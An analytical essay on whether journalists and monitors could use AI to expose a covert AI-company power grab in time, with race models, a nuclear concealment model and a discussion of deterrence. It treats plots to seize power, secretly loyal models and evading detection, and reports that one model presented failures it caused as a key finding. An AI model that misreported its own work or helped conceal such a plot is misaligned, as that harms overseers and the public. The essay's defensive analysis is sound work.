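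### Epoch AI's test on its own work

*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six recent models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. People graded the results by hand against the standard for employees. Two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analyzing a data center, the task most relevant here, but no model met the employee standard on any task.

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 percent and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra 65 percent, although the two roughly tie on Epoch AI's index of benchmark results. An outsider who chose an assistant by its benchmark scores could therefore pick a much weaker one. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better human work, which is a problem when a model is supposed to check its own conclusions.

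At least some models are improving quickly. In the first round of the test, published in October, six models attempted 11 tasks (Mantell and Stewart 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra tied for the lead at 65 percent. If the two rounds are comparable, Anthropic's best score rose by 17 points in about six weeks, while OpenAI's stayed the same.

A score of 65 percent overstates how close the models are to automation. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) explain in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the models may have met the easier requirements and missed the harder ones, and that the same work from a human employee would have been rejected or sent back. The grades also measure quality, not the hours an analyst saves after correcting the output.

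In the October round, GPT-6 Astra made a mistake that would be especially dangerous for someone looking for a plot. It ran a pilot experiment on other models and set their output limit too low, so 22 percent of the runs couldn't return an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. An AI searching a county's permit database with a year of records missing could similarly report that a company had suddenly stopped applying for permits.

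With contractor-level help, one experienced analyst could plausibly supervise work on many known sites at once. The analyst would still have to review each result, and someone would have to find the sites first.

### Searching images and locating photographs

Image-search tools convert each small patch of a satellite image into a list of numbers, so that patches with similar content get similar lists. An analyst clicks on an example patch, and the tool returns the patches with the most similar lists. The tool in *Lens* (2026) searched 1.31 million patches in 436 milliseconds.

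The tool's accuracy was much less impressive. In a search for circular irrigated fields, only about 45 percent of the area it marked was correct, however strict the setting. At the loosest setting it found 55 percent of what it should have, and at the strictest it found 27 percent. The median search of the full collection returned 136,653 patches, more than a tenth of the total. An analyst who spent five seconds on each would need about 190 hours, so the tool saves time only if something else narrows the results first.

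Searching with a written description is harder still. *Zero-Shot Satellite Image Retrieval through Joint Embeddings* (2026) tested a system for finding places hit by disasters. A query took about a second, but at best 10.5 percent of the results were within 50 kilometers of the right place. The system did best on British floods, where half the results were that close, and worst on American wildfires, where none were. It had written descriptions for only a small sample of the world's images. Describing the rest would probably improve the results but cost more. *EarthEmbeddingExplorer* (2026), a similar search tool, sometimes returned patches of ocean as matches for a picture of rainforest.

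A purpose-built tool can do better, as Joshua Clymer's classifier did with large data centers, and so can a system that starts from a tip. *A Multi-Agent Feedback System for Detecting and Describing News Events* (2026) describes one that extracts a place and a period from a news article, fetches the satellite images and checks whether they show the event. If they don't, the system tries another place, taking the earlier failure into account. Epoch AI's staff did much the same by hand when a newspaper report led them to Amazon's buildings in Mississippi, and software could do it for every local report of a large land sale.

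The New York Times has shown what AI can achieve in a narrow search. Nieman Lab's *For the first time, two Pulitzer winners disclosed using AI* counts the newspaper's work on Israeli weapons among the first prizewinning reporting to disclose the use of AI. In 2023, the newspaper's journalists trained an AI tool to look for bomb craters in satellite images of southern Gaza. The tool flagged more than 1,600 possible craters. Reporters looked at every one, discarded shadows, water towers and old craters, measured the rest, and identified 208 that were wide enough to suggest 2,000-pound bombs. They published in December, about a month after the end of the six-week period of the war they had studied.

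AI probably made the search possible in that case, because a few reporters could hardly have covered the whole area by eye in the time they had. But they knew what a crater looks like and which territory to search. Someone hunting for a secret data center might not know which region to search or what the building looks like from above.

Photographs taken on the ground can help identify the region a site is in. A builder might post a picture of a site without saying where it is, and AI can try to work out the location from road markings, vegetation or the skyline. *Where on Earth?* (2025) tested 13 models that could search the web. The best, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, averaged 56 percent accuracy. That model is well over a year old, so current ones are likely to do better.

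*GEO-Detective* (2025) more than halved the share of "unknown" answers by giving models tools and a multi-step strategy. The additional answers are only an improvement if they are right, though, and *REVERSE* (2026) warns that access to tools doesn't make a model reliable. The model still has to choose which part of the picture to examine, what to search for and which results to trust. But an analyst can easily check a proposed location against a satellite image, so even a tool that is right only half the time can save days of searching.

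### Reading records and tracing owners

Epoch AI uses AI mainly to find documents. If its researchers know only roughly where a data center is and can't spot it in published images, AI tools search text sources for a more precise address, and often find one in a permit. The tools also locate and search local governments' permit databases, though staff sometimes have to look for the exact figure themselves. AI suits this work because the records are scattered and tedious to read. But some local governments don't put their permits online, so AI tools can't search them.

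Journalists have taken up AI for the same reason. A record eight winners and finalists of the 2026 Pulitzer Prizes disclosed using it, mainly to search large sets of documents, according to The Decoder's *This year's Pulitzer Prizes saw a record number of winners disclose AI*. The Wall Street Journal used a model to summarize thousands of public documents about floods in Texas. The Associated Press searched tens of thousands of leaked documents about Chinese surveillance technology, and its project still took three years and numerous interviews (Peltz, 2026). The Journal's work better shows what outsiders can do, because it didn't need a leak.

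Summaries also introduce errors. *GauntletScore* (2026), a paper on automated fact-checking, cites an October 2026 ranking of how often models hallucinate, which here means making a claim that the source they were given doesn't support. The rate ranged from 6.5 to 19.2 percent for the latest models from four leading American companies. At those rates, an analyst who had a model summarize 200 permits could expect between 13 and 38 of the summaries to contain an unsupported claim. If the model invented the number of gas turbines, the analyst could see a discrepancy where none existed.

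Tracing owners starts with extracting names from text. The closest measurement of how well AI does this comes from cybersecurity. *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (2026), a survey of the field, cites a comparison in which seven chatbots did about 25 percent worse than specialized models at extracting names and other key terms. Those chatbots are several generations old, and today's would very likely narrow or close the gap.

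When no document names a company's owner, as with many companies registered in Delaware, better data extraction won't reveal who it is. AI can still help by comparing clues across sources, such as an address or a lawyer that two companies share. Such links suggest a connection but rarely prove one, since one law firm may act for hundreds of unrelated clients.

### Checking what the AI found

AI makes leads easier to find, so analysts spend more of their effort checking them, and people are inclined to let AI do that too. *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (2026) describes two experiments in which 705 politically diverse Americans discussed headlines with chatbots. On the whole, the conversations made people trust true headlines more and false ones less. But participants also changed their minds when the chatbot's check was wrong or inconclusive. An analyst who already half-believes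 in a plot could easily do the same.

Checking one model's answer with a second model may not help much. Models trained on similar data can make the same mistake, so matching answers can't count as two independent observations.

*GauntletScore* cites a database by Damien Charlotin that listed 2,292 court cases involving fabricated or suspect AI content by November 2026. One California attorney had to pay $5,000 for citing a case that doesn't exist. In September the Tenth Circuit, a federal appeals court, proposed that a human verify every citation and quotation in any filing prepared with generative AI. Outsiders who accuse an AI company of plotting a power grab would benefit from the same rule, because a single invented permit could discredit everything else they had found.

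### Forged evidence and false leads

People are poor at recognizing forgeries by eye. *Human performance in detecting deepfakes* (Diel et al., 2024) combined 56 studies and found an average accuracy of about 56 percent. Accuracy for still images was 53 percent, barely above the 50 percent expected from guessing.

Detection software has trouble with unfamiliar forgeries. *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra et al., 2025) tested freely available detectors on fakes that had circulated online. On a standard measure of accuracy, the image detectors scored 45 percent lower than on older test sets. Commercial detectors did better but still fell short of human forensic analysts. *Deep fake geography?* (Zhao et al., 2021) showed that AI could make a satellite image of a neighborhood in Tacoma, Washington, look like Seattle or Beijing. Image generators have improved since both papers, and most detection research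 concerns faces and news pictures, so outsiders shouldn't assume they would recognize a forged permit or satellite image.

Outsiders can often check a suspect image or document against another source instead of judging whether it looks real. An analyst who doubts a satellite image of a building can buy another from a different company, because the building will still be there next week. The office that issued a permit can confirm that it is genuine. To get past such checks, a forger would have to deceive several independent organizations for as long as anyone kept asking. These checks work poorly for events that are over, such as a meeting or a delivery, and for records that only one party holds.

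Forgeries can also discredit monitors. If monitors published a convincing fake that showed a secret robot factory, and the forgery was later exposed, few people would believe their next warning, even if it was true. The legal scholars Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron coined the term "liar's dividend" for a related effect, in which a guilty party can dismiss real evidence as fake because people know that convincing fakes exist. An AI company could claim that a genuine drone photograph was fake, and many people would find that plausible.

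Enough false leads can hide a real one even if they aren't convincing. Suppose a small team can check 50 leads a week and usually receives 40. If AI-written tips raise the total to 1,000, and only one is real, the team has a 5 percent chance of checking it that week. AI can also sort the tips. If it discarded 95 percent of the false ones and wrongly discarded 20 percent of real ones, about 51 would remain, and the team would have a nearly 80 percent chance of checking the real one.

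How well software can sort leads depends on whether false ones look different from real ones. The people writing false leads may have the same software or better, and they can also target the software itself. *Fact2Fiction* (2026) showed that planted evidence can mislead AI agents that check facts by searching the web.

### When the plotters have the better model

In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, Allison and Herzog (2025) argue that AI could help states hide weapons programs faster than it helps others find them. They describe the balance with a simple index:

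Relative advantage = ability to evade detection − ability to detect

The starting values are 20 for the ability to evade and 50 for the ability to detect, and the difference of −30 clearly favors the detectors. These numbers are illustrative, and the argument is about how each ability grows. The ability to evade grows smoothly, because companies improve general-purpose AI for commercial reasons and that AI also helps with designing and hiding weapons. The ability to detect has historically grown in jumps after a crisis. For example, inspectors gained wider powers only after the discovery of Iraq's secret nuclear program in 1991. Between crises, promising methods may sit unused for years while agencies validate them and governments argue about sovereignty.

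Journalists and other outsiders who watch AI companies can use a new model on the day it comes out, without an international agency's approval, so their detection tools improve as commercial models do. Their data improve much more slowly. A better model can't extract one building's electricity use from statewide sales figures, and getting that measurement would require a new law or a new survey.

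Allison and Herzog also discuss an objection by the political scientist Alexander Montgomery, who suggests that states may struggle to absorb new technologies into their nuclear programs. Even if they do, that is little reassurance about an AI company, whose staff built the technology and use it every day.

The plotters may also have a model that nobody else can use. Linford (2026) reports in *Anthropic opens Fable 5.2 as checkable proof reshapes trust* that in November 2026 Anthropic released Fable 5.2 to all paying customers but limited Mythos 5.2, its counterpart without the same safeguards, to vetted groups. Executives could have a newer model than either. Outsiders who relied on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, would be further behind. Mantell and Stewart report that in cybersecurity the best of these matched the leading closed models from six to seven months earlier.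 If a company had also kept its newest model internal for three months, its executives would be nine or ten months ahead of such outsiders in that field.

Having a better AI model than outsiders have would help a covert group a great deal in planning a deception or persuading an official. It would help less in hiding a large building, because the group would have to falsify many independent records without leaving a single contradiction for outsiders to find. A group that diverts existing chips has fewer records to falsify, so a better model would give it the greatest advantage in the case that is already hardest to detect.

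### Who controls the images and the models

Outsiders can quickly lose access to satellite images, as they did during a war in the Middle East in 2026. Planet Labs, a Californian satellite company, first delayed its images of the region by 96 hours and in March extended the delay to 14 days, according to American Bazaar (2026). On April 4 the company said it would indefinitely withhold images of Iran and the surrounding conflict zone, including those taken since March 9, and that it expected to do so until the war ended. Shakil (2026) reports that the US government had asked all providers of satellite images to do the same.

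A 14-day delay would hardly matter to someone following the construction of a data center, which usually takes many months, but an indefinite delay could hide the whole project. News organizations had used the images to verify strikes and assess damage, and several said the restriction could seriously hamper their work, according to TheWrap's *Satellite Company Halts Distribution of Images That Help Press Cover Iran War* (2026). European public satellites offered a partial substitute. TheWrap's report included one of their pictures, which showed smoke from a drone strike near the Gulf of Oman. But such free images are too coarse for counting a data center's cooling fans.

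The American government restricted these images for military reasons, and an AI company couldn't have done so alone. But a group with allies in government could ask for the same restriction on images of a data center and cite national security, particularly if the data center did classified work. American imaging companies operate under federal licenses, so they have a strong incentive to comply.

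Some sources belong to the companies that outsiders want to watch. Epoch AI uses Google Earth to search for data centers, and Google owns more AI computing capacity than any other company. LinkedIn, which holds many of the professional profiles that reveal staff movements, belongs to Microsoft. Google became a shareholder in Planet Labs in 2017, when it sold its satellite business to Planet. In 2025, Planet announced a partnership with Anthropic to analyze its images with Claude. Monitors therefore can't treat these sources as fully independent of the firms they are investigating, though none of this suggests that anyone has altered an image or a profile to protect an AI company.

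Data companies can also cut off a customer by enforcing their terms of use. In 2017, LinkedIn told the analytics company hiQ to stop collecting public profiles, and after five years in court, hiQ lost because it had broken LinkedIn's user agreement. LinkedIn said it was protecting its members' privacy, but whatever the reason, an outsider who depended on the same data would have lost access to it.

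Access to AI models can end even faster. Late on a Friday afternoon in June 2026, the White House imposed export controls that shut down Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Mowshowitz's *AI #173*, the administration was reacting to a method of getting around Fable's safeguards. Mowshowitz thought the danger was exaggerated because weaker models could find the same software flaws. Anthropic has since released newer versions, but a newsroom that had built its searches around Fable would have had to rebuild them that weekend.

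An outsider who uses a company's model to investigate that company also risks alerting the plotters. The questions pass through the company's servers, where staff might be able to read them, and even a few searches about one building could reveal that someone is interested. The outsider can avoid this by using a rival's model or running an open-weight model on a private computer. Open-weight models can be less accurate, but the gap depends on the task. In *Where on Earth?*, the best open-weight model located photographs with 35 percent accuracy, against 56 percent for Gemini. But in the cybersecurity comparison, a small open model did nearly as well as a commercial one at deciding whether a message was relevant.

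### What is now cheap and what still needs people

AI has greatly reduced the time analysts spend on tasks whose results they can specify exactly, such as finding every permit that mentions a gas turbine, listing the companies at one address, or fetching each new image of a site. Epoch AI dropped basic chart-making from its October test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that step. Outsiders can therefore watch hundreds of known sites and companies continuously, where they once had to choose a few.

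People still have to decide what is worth looking for and whether an oddity means anything. They also have to do work that searching public data can't replace, such as visiting a site, persuading a county clerk to open a file, or calling a supposed tenant. An official who receives a warning will also want to know who vouches for it.

In the Madoff case, a good model could have explained Harry Markopolos's argument about options to the SEC staff who didn't understand it, probably within minutes. But someone would still have had to call the depository and ask whether it held the shares Madoff claimed to own.

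## Whether exposure can come before the power grab succeeds

AI can speed up analysis, but it doesn't make a quarterly filing appear sooner or shorten the wait for someone with authority to call a depository, even if the call itself takes minutes. How much this helps outsiders therefore depends on how much of the delay comes from analysis and how much AI speeds up the plot.

### The race in days

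Let d be the number of days from the first preparatory step until a trace exists and outsiders can get the data. Let a be the days they need to analyze the data without AI, and c the days that corroboration, publication and the first response take. Without AI, conversion takes T days. If AI makes analysis k times as fast and conversion m times as fast, then:

Exposure time = d + a/k + c

Conversion time = T/m

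Exposure can stop the attempt only if d + a/k + c is less than T/m.

Suppose d is 45 days, a is 60, c is 30 and T is 365. These numbers are invented. Without AI on either side, exposure takes 135 days and comes 230 days before the point of no return. If AI makes analysis ten times as fast, exposure takes 81 days. If analysis were instant, exposure would still take 75 days.

The plotters have AI too. If it makes conversion three times as fast, the attempt takes 122 days. Outsiders without AI would expose it 13 days too late, while outsiders with tenfold faster analysis would have 41 days to spare. But if AI makes conversion more than about 4.9 times as fast, conversion takes less than 75 days, and outsiders can't expose the attempt in time however fast their analysis is.

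| Situation | d | a/k | c | Exposure time | Exposure comes first if m is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI in the analysis | 45 | 60 | 30 | 135 days | 2.7 |
| Analysis ten times as fast | 45 | 6 | 30 | 81 days | 4.5 |
| Instant analysis | 45 | 0 | 30 | 75 days | 4.9 |
| Tenfold analysis, faster data | 15 | 6 | 30 | 51 days | 7.2 |
| Tenfold analysis, prepared response | 45 | 6 | 10 | 61 days | 6.0 |
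| Tenfold analysis, faster data and prepared response | 15 | 6 | 10 | 31 days | 11.8 |
| Tenfold analysis, slow data | 210 | 6 | 30 | 246 days | 1.5 |

Making the analysis ten times faster saves 54 days, and any further speedup can save at most six more. After that, getting the data a month sooner saves five times as much time as making the analysis instant. Outsiders could get data sooner if somebody paid for more frequent images, or if governments published grid applications as they arrived. A regulator could respond faster by deciding in advance what evidence would lead it to demand an audit, and who would carry out the audit.

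In the last row, d is 210 days, roughly the gap between dated observations of Google's third building in Omaha. Even with excellent analysis, outsiders would be too late to stop a plot that AI had sped up by only half. A slow response can add an even longer delay, as in the Madoff case, where c was more than eight years.

Monitors could also publish sooner by not waiting to corroborate their findings, but they would raise more false alarms. Preparing a response in advance saves time without weakening the evidence.

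### Steps that AI can't speed up

Using one value of m for the whole plot flatters the plotters, because some steps depend on people and equipment that they don't control. If f days of the plot can't go any faster, and AI makes the rest x times as fast, then:

Conversion time = f + (T − f)/x

This is a form of Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that the slowest part of a job limits how much the whole job can speed up. For example, The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* reports that AI writes code so quickly at Anthropic that human review has become the bottleneck.

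If AI can't shorten 90 of the 365 days, conversion takes at least 90 days, and outsiders who need 81 days finish first however good the plotters' AI is. If only 30 days are fixed, the plotters finish first once AI makes the rest about 6.6 times as fast. If both sides have very good AI, the result depends on which side has the longer unavoidable waits. The plotters may have to wait for a factory or a ministry, and the outsiders for data and for somebody to act.

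### How much AI could speed up a plot

The case for very fast conversion begins with AI research. AI that can do this research improves its successors, which then do it even faster. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, another Forethought paper, gives a probability of about 60 percent that this process would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about 20 percent that it would compress more than ten. In a discussion of the paper, Tom Davidson agreed that it was fair to criticize its simulations for understating the uncertainty about how far software can improve, and so giving too little weight to the most dramatic outcomes.

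Forethought expects such AI to transform the plot as well, and argues in *AI-Enabled Coups* that one project's AI could contribute more intellectual work to military research in months than the rest of the world does in a decade. If the whole plot sped up as much as AI research did, three years of progress in one year would mean an m of about 3, and ten years of progress in one year would put m far beyond the limit of 4.9. But even if a model can design a weapon in a day, building it may take longer.

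Present speeds are much lower. One of the best current estimates is METR's judgment that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, though both METR and Anthropic were very uncertain how to interpret the evidence. Participants in a survey METR (2026) published in May thought AI had made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable and about three times as fast, but METR expects the speed figure to overstate the gain in value. Asked the same question about value for different dates, participants gave 1.3 for March 2025 and 2 for March 2026, and predicted 2.5 for March 2027.

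At an m of 2, exposure would come first in every row of the table except the one with slow data. That is some reassurance for now, but forecasters expect the speed-up to grow. The AI Futures Project forecasts when a leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of its forecasters, estimated in mid-2026 that AI was making coding twice as fast, and that this milestone would come when AI made it about 20 times as fast. He also estimated that the speed-up minus 1 was doubling every five months. That figure would have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes slightly more than four doublings, or about 21 months. This would put the milestone in the spring of 2028.

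Kokotajlo's median was similar in AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), which moved it from late 2029 to mid-2028. The mid-2026 forecasts assume that development goes as fast as technically possible, and one of Kokotajlo's colleagues gives the milestone only a 60 percent chance of arriving by January 2030. The group has also lowered its estimate of the chance of a very fast acceleration afterward, because applying a software improvement requires training a new model, which takes time.

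Even a twentyfold speed-up in coding wouldn't make m equal to 20. The speed-up would probably help most with hacking and with training a secretly loyal model, and least with winning over a general.

### Institutions, factories and drones

People who expect conversion to stay slow can point to how long it takes to dismantle a democracy. In AXRP's interview, Davidson distinguishes a military coup, in which soldiers seize power abruptly, from an executive coup, in which a head of state removes the checks on his own power. Venezuela, a fairly healthy democracy for decades, became authoritarian through a long struggle in which its future leader spent time in jail. Mature democracies have been robust against military coups, partly because soldiers expect one another to obey the constitution.

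AI advice could help a leader win more power struggles, but courts and elections would still follow their own schedules. Replacing soldiers and officials with AI would remove many of the obstacles to a power grab, but only once the state had deployed such systems. The plotters may be able to speed up an army's purchases of them, though they can't set the army's schedule.

Building a private force is also slow if it requires new factories. Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, find that a new factory can take as little as six to nine months in China but usually takes more than two years in the West. Converting an existing car plant takes six to ten months. During the Second World War, the United States took four years to build a synthetic rubber industry from almost nothing, even though the work was urgent and had government money. Denain and Rivière assume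 that human managers and engineers are in charge, so very capable AI might build faster.

Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, considers a more advanced economy, in which AI can do all human cognitive work and operate robots. Using data on what 402 American industries buy from one another, Binder calculates that a fully automated economy could double its output roughly every year. But the robots and automated factories don't exist yet, so starting from today, the first doubling of overall production would take several years, and even doubling electricity generation would take about four.

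Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* agrees that rapid physical growth would start after the acceleration in AI research, and argues that it would go more slowly. At first AI would direct human workers, which the paper suggests could raise physical output tenfold within a few years. Later, fully automated factories could copy themselves about once a year. A plot that had to wait for either stage would give outsiders plenty of time to detect it.

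The main disagreement is about how much physical force a plot needs. National output matters in a long war, but Forethought notes that coups have succeeded with just a few battalions when they could keep other forces from intervening. Small drones are much easier to produce than humanoid robots. Denain and Rivière estimate that the world made about 16 million drones in 2025, against 16,000 humanoids. Production of the small attack drones used in Ukraine began in workshops, without conventional factories, and grew to more than 2 million a year.

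Ten thousand drones would be less than 0.1% of the drones produced worldwide in 2025. A group that needed only that many might not need to build a factory, and its slowest step could instead be gaining access to the people it wanted to threaten. So although manufacturing delays are good evidence that nobody could quickly build a force to rival a national army, they are weak evidence that a coup would take a long time.

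### A new data center compared with diverted chips

A group that needs a new data center gives outsiders the most time to detect it. According to Epoch AI, the Stargate site in Abilene takes around two years to build, and about 3,000 people were working there in July 2025. AI development is often compared to the Manhattan Project, which Epoch AI considers misleading because a project this large is much harder to hide.

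If building takes 18 months, an exposure time of 135 days leaves more than a year to spare, even if AI doesn't speed up the analysis. AI could help the group design the building and order parts, but suppliers would still have to deliver transformers and workers would still have to install them. Colossus reportedly went up in 122 days, which is still longer than the 81 days exposure takes in the example with tenfold faster analysis. Exposure could also come in time after the data center opens, since the group would still have to use the computers. Outsiders could be too late if nobody looked at the site for seven months, or if they found it early but accepted a false account of its purpose.

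Diversion removes most of that time. In the earlier 18-month example, a plot that used existing chips left its first outward trace, a government contract, in month 14, and the inquiry opened seven months too late. If AI had made the six months of analysis ten times as fast, the inquiry would have opened late in month 19, still more than a month and a half too late. Even with instant analysis, it would have opened a month too late.

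A faster response could have come in time. The point of no return comes four months, or about 120 days, after the contract. The data take 30 of those days and the faster analysis takes 18, which leaves 72 for the response instead of the original 120. If the plotters' AI cut the four months to two, the response would have to begin within 12 days of the analysis. An agency that first had to work out whether it had jurisdiction would probably miss that deadline.

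Diverted chips make only some kinds of plot fast. The 15,000 H100s in the earlier example of a 20-megawatt diversion are less than 1 percent of the capacity OpenAI used at the end of 2025. A secret attempt to train a much better model with so few chips would probably fall behind the company's own public work. But if the company's ordinary research produces the model executives want, they can run it on a small number of chips.

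Outsiders would have a better chance of exposing a power grab in time if they could see how a company divided up its computing. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies publish this, along with how much research AI performs and how well people oversee AI agents, and includes a snapshot of Anthropic's own figures. Regular reports like this could shorten d by months if an independent evaluator checked them. However, a private project that used 1 percent of the chips could easily go unnoticed within a category such as "research", so the evaluator would also have to see who started each job.

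### A nuclear model of the same race

The index that Allison and Herzog use for hidden nuclear weapons programs is part of a larger mathematical model. It tracks the gap over ten years between concealment, P(t), which starts at 20, and detection, D(t), which starts at 50.

Concealment grows smoothly along an S-shaped curve:

P(t) = 120 ÷ (1 + 5e^(−gt))

Here t is the time in years and g sets the speed of growth. The ceiling of 120 stands for physical limits, such as the supply of materials. Detection grows in steps. In the standard version it gains 5 points after three years and 4 more after seven. The gap then determines how likely a hidden program is to come to light:

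Probability of detection = 0.10 + 0.90 ÷ (1 + e^(0.4 × (P − D)))

The 0.10 is a minimum, because there is always some chance of discovery. An earlier equation in the paper has the opposite sign in the exponent, which would make detection more likely as concealment improved, but the published results fit the version used here.

Under this formula, the chance of finding a program falls sharply as concealment gains on detection. The chance is 98 percent when detection is 10 points ahead, 55 percent when the two are level, and less than 12 percent when concealment is 10 points ahead. The outcome therefore depends almost entirely on when concealment overtakes detection.

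Allison and Herzog consider three growth rates for concealment, corresponding to a doubling every three years ("Limited AI"), every 25 months ("Disruptive AI") and every seven months ("Transformative AI"). They run each case with ordinary detection and with a "moonshot," a large program that adds 12 points after one year, 10 after three and 10 after six, and also makes detection more sensitive to the gap. The crossover times in the table follow from these formulas.

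| Growth of concealment | Concealment overtakes detection | With the moonshot | Chance of at least one undetected program in ten years | With the moonshot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited AI | After 6.3 years | Not within ten years | 16% | 0.3% |
| Disruptive AI | After 4.4 years | After 7.2 years | 23% | 12% |
| Transformative AI | After 1.1 years | After 1.4 years | 33% | 32% |

Better detection almost eliminates the risk when concealment improves slowly, but does almost nothing when it improves fast. In the Transformative case, three large upgrades delay the point at which concealment overtakes detection by only about four months. The paper finds that when growth is steep, bringing an upgrade forward by two years reduces the risk more than doubling its size does. The near-zero risk in the Limited case depends partly on the model stopping at ten years, because concealment would overtake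 even the moonshot about four months later.

These percentages also depend on how often states try. The model's assumed rate is 0.05 attempts a year, or half an attempt per decade on average. Ten technically capable states would produce that rate if each had a 0.5 percent chance of starting a secret program in any year. In the Transformative case, an average of 0.40 attempts per decade go undetected, or about four in five.

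In another version, states attempt secret programs more often when they think they can avoid detection. The rate of attempts can reach four times its starting value once concealment is far ahead of detection. The chance of at least one undetected program stays at 16 percent in the Limited case but rises to 30 percent in the Disruptive case and 76 percent in the Transformative case. Allison and Herzog could not measure the size of this effect, so they chose one that seemed plausible, and the results are very sensitive to that choice.

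### How far the comparison holds

New data centers resemble the part of a nuclear program that inspectors can watch most easily. Enriching uranium or separating plutonium takes large facilities and can release detectable traces, whereas a state can assemble the finished weapon in a small laboratory. Monitoring has therefore concentrated on the material. Chips play a similar part in AI, so detection probably starts out ahead of a group that has to acquire them, as it does in the model.

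Diversion is different because the group already has the chips. Its position is more like that of a state with a stock of plutonium and no inspectors. Starting values of 20 and 50 would be far too optimistic for outsiders here, and Allison and Herzog say their simulation results hold for other starting values only if detection begins ahead. The model therefore can't show how outsiders would fare against diversion.

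The two sides' growth rates also don't carry over exactly to AI companies, because outsiders' analysis improves with each commercial model, while their access to data grows in steps. A realistic version would have to treat analysis and access separately, because better analysis can't make up for missing data.

The model also considers only whether a program is discovered, not when, so it could count a power grab as detected even if outsiders found it a week too late. It also leaves out false alarms. It is better evidence for investing in detection early than for any particular probability of catching an AI company.

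### Deterrence and the temptation to move faster

Exposure can also prevent an attempt that never begins. Suppose that a potential plotter expects to succeed unless outsiders expose the plot in time, and let q be the probability that they do. If the plotter cares only about the expected result, an attempt is unattractive when:

q > gain ÷ (gain + loss)

Here gain is how much the plotter values success, and loss is how bad exposure would be for them. If the two are equal, a 50 percent chance of timely exposure is enough to deter. If the plotter values success nine times as much as avoiding punishment, the chance has to exceed 90 percent. The head of a leading AI company already has wealth, influence and freedom to lose, which makes deterrence easier. Someone who expected to lose the company anyway might be much harder to deter.

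Forethought suggests that many people who might seize power are opportunists who would act only if they had an easy chance. Removing easy chances could then prevent most attempts, even if a determined plotter could get around the safeguards. The nuclear model gives some idea of how large this effect could be. In its Transformative case, the moonshot reduces the expected number of undetected programs by only 2.5 percent if states attempt them at a constant rate, but by 37.5 percent if states respond to their chances of success, mainly because fewer of them try.

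Publicity can also weaken the attempt. Davidson argues that a coup works by seeming to have already succeeded. This point draws on Naunihal Singh's *Seizing Power*, which argues that soldiers want to be on the winning side. If the plan becomes public beforehand, officers who would have stayed silent know that others object too. This effect would be much weaker in an automated army, because machines loyal to the plotters wouldn't change sides when people objected.

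But the prospect of exposure can change how plotters behave. Allison and Herzog borrow the political scientist Vipin Narang's three terms for the strategies of states that want nuclear weapons. A hedging state develops its abilities legally and puts off the decision to build a weapon. A hiding state builds one in secret, and a sprinting state races to finish. A hiding state may start to sprint if it fears exposure, although a sudden improvement in detection could also make it pause or give up.

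All three responses are possible at an AI company. Better satellite coverage might persuade a group planning a secret data center to give up, or to divert chips instead. Hedging would be even harder to recognize, because a company that hasn't decided to misuse its computing, robotics and government contracts would build them up as any successful company does. Deterring the most visible kind of plot is still worthwhile if the alternatives are slower or less likely to succeed, but a fall in the number of suspicious buildings wouldn't prove that fewer people were plotting.

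Sprinting is most dangerous when outsiders have revealed their suspicions but aren't ready to act. Suppose that a plot has 100 days left, and a journalist's question leads the group to skip its remaining precautions and finish in 20. A response that takes 30 days would now come too late, though one that takes 10 days would still work. The rushed attempt may also be clumsier and easier to defeat, so some groups would stop instead. Outsiders can't know in advance whether a group would sprint or stop, so they have good reason to settle who will respond, and how, before anyone asks the company a question.
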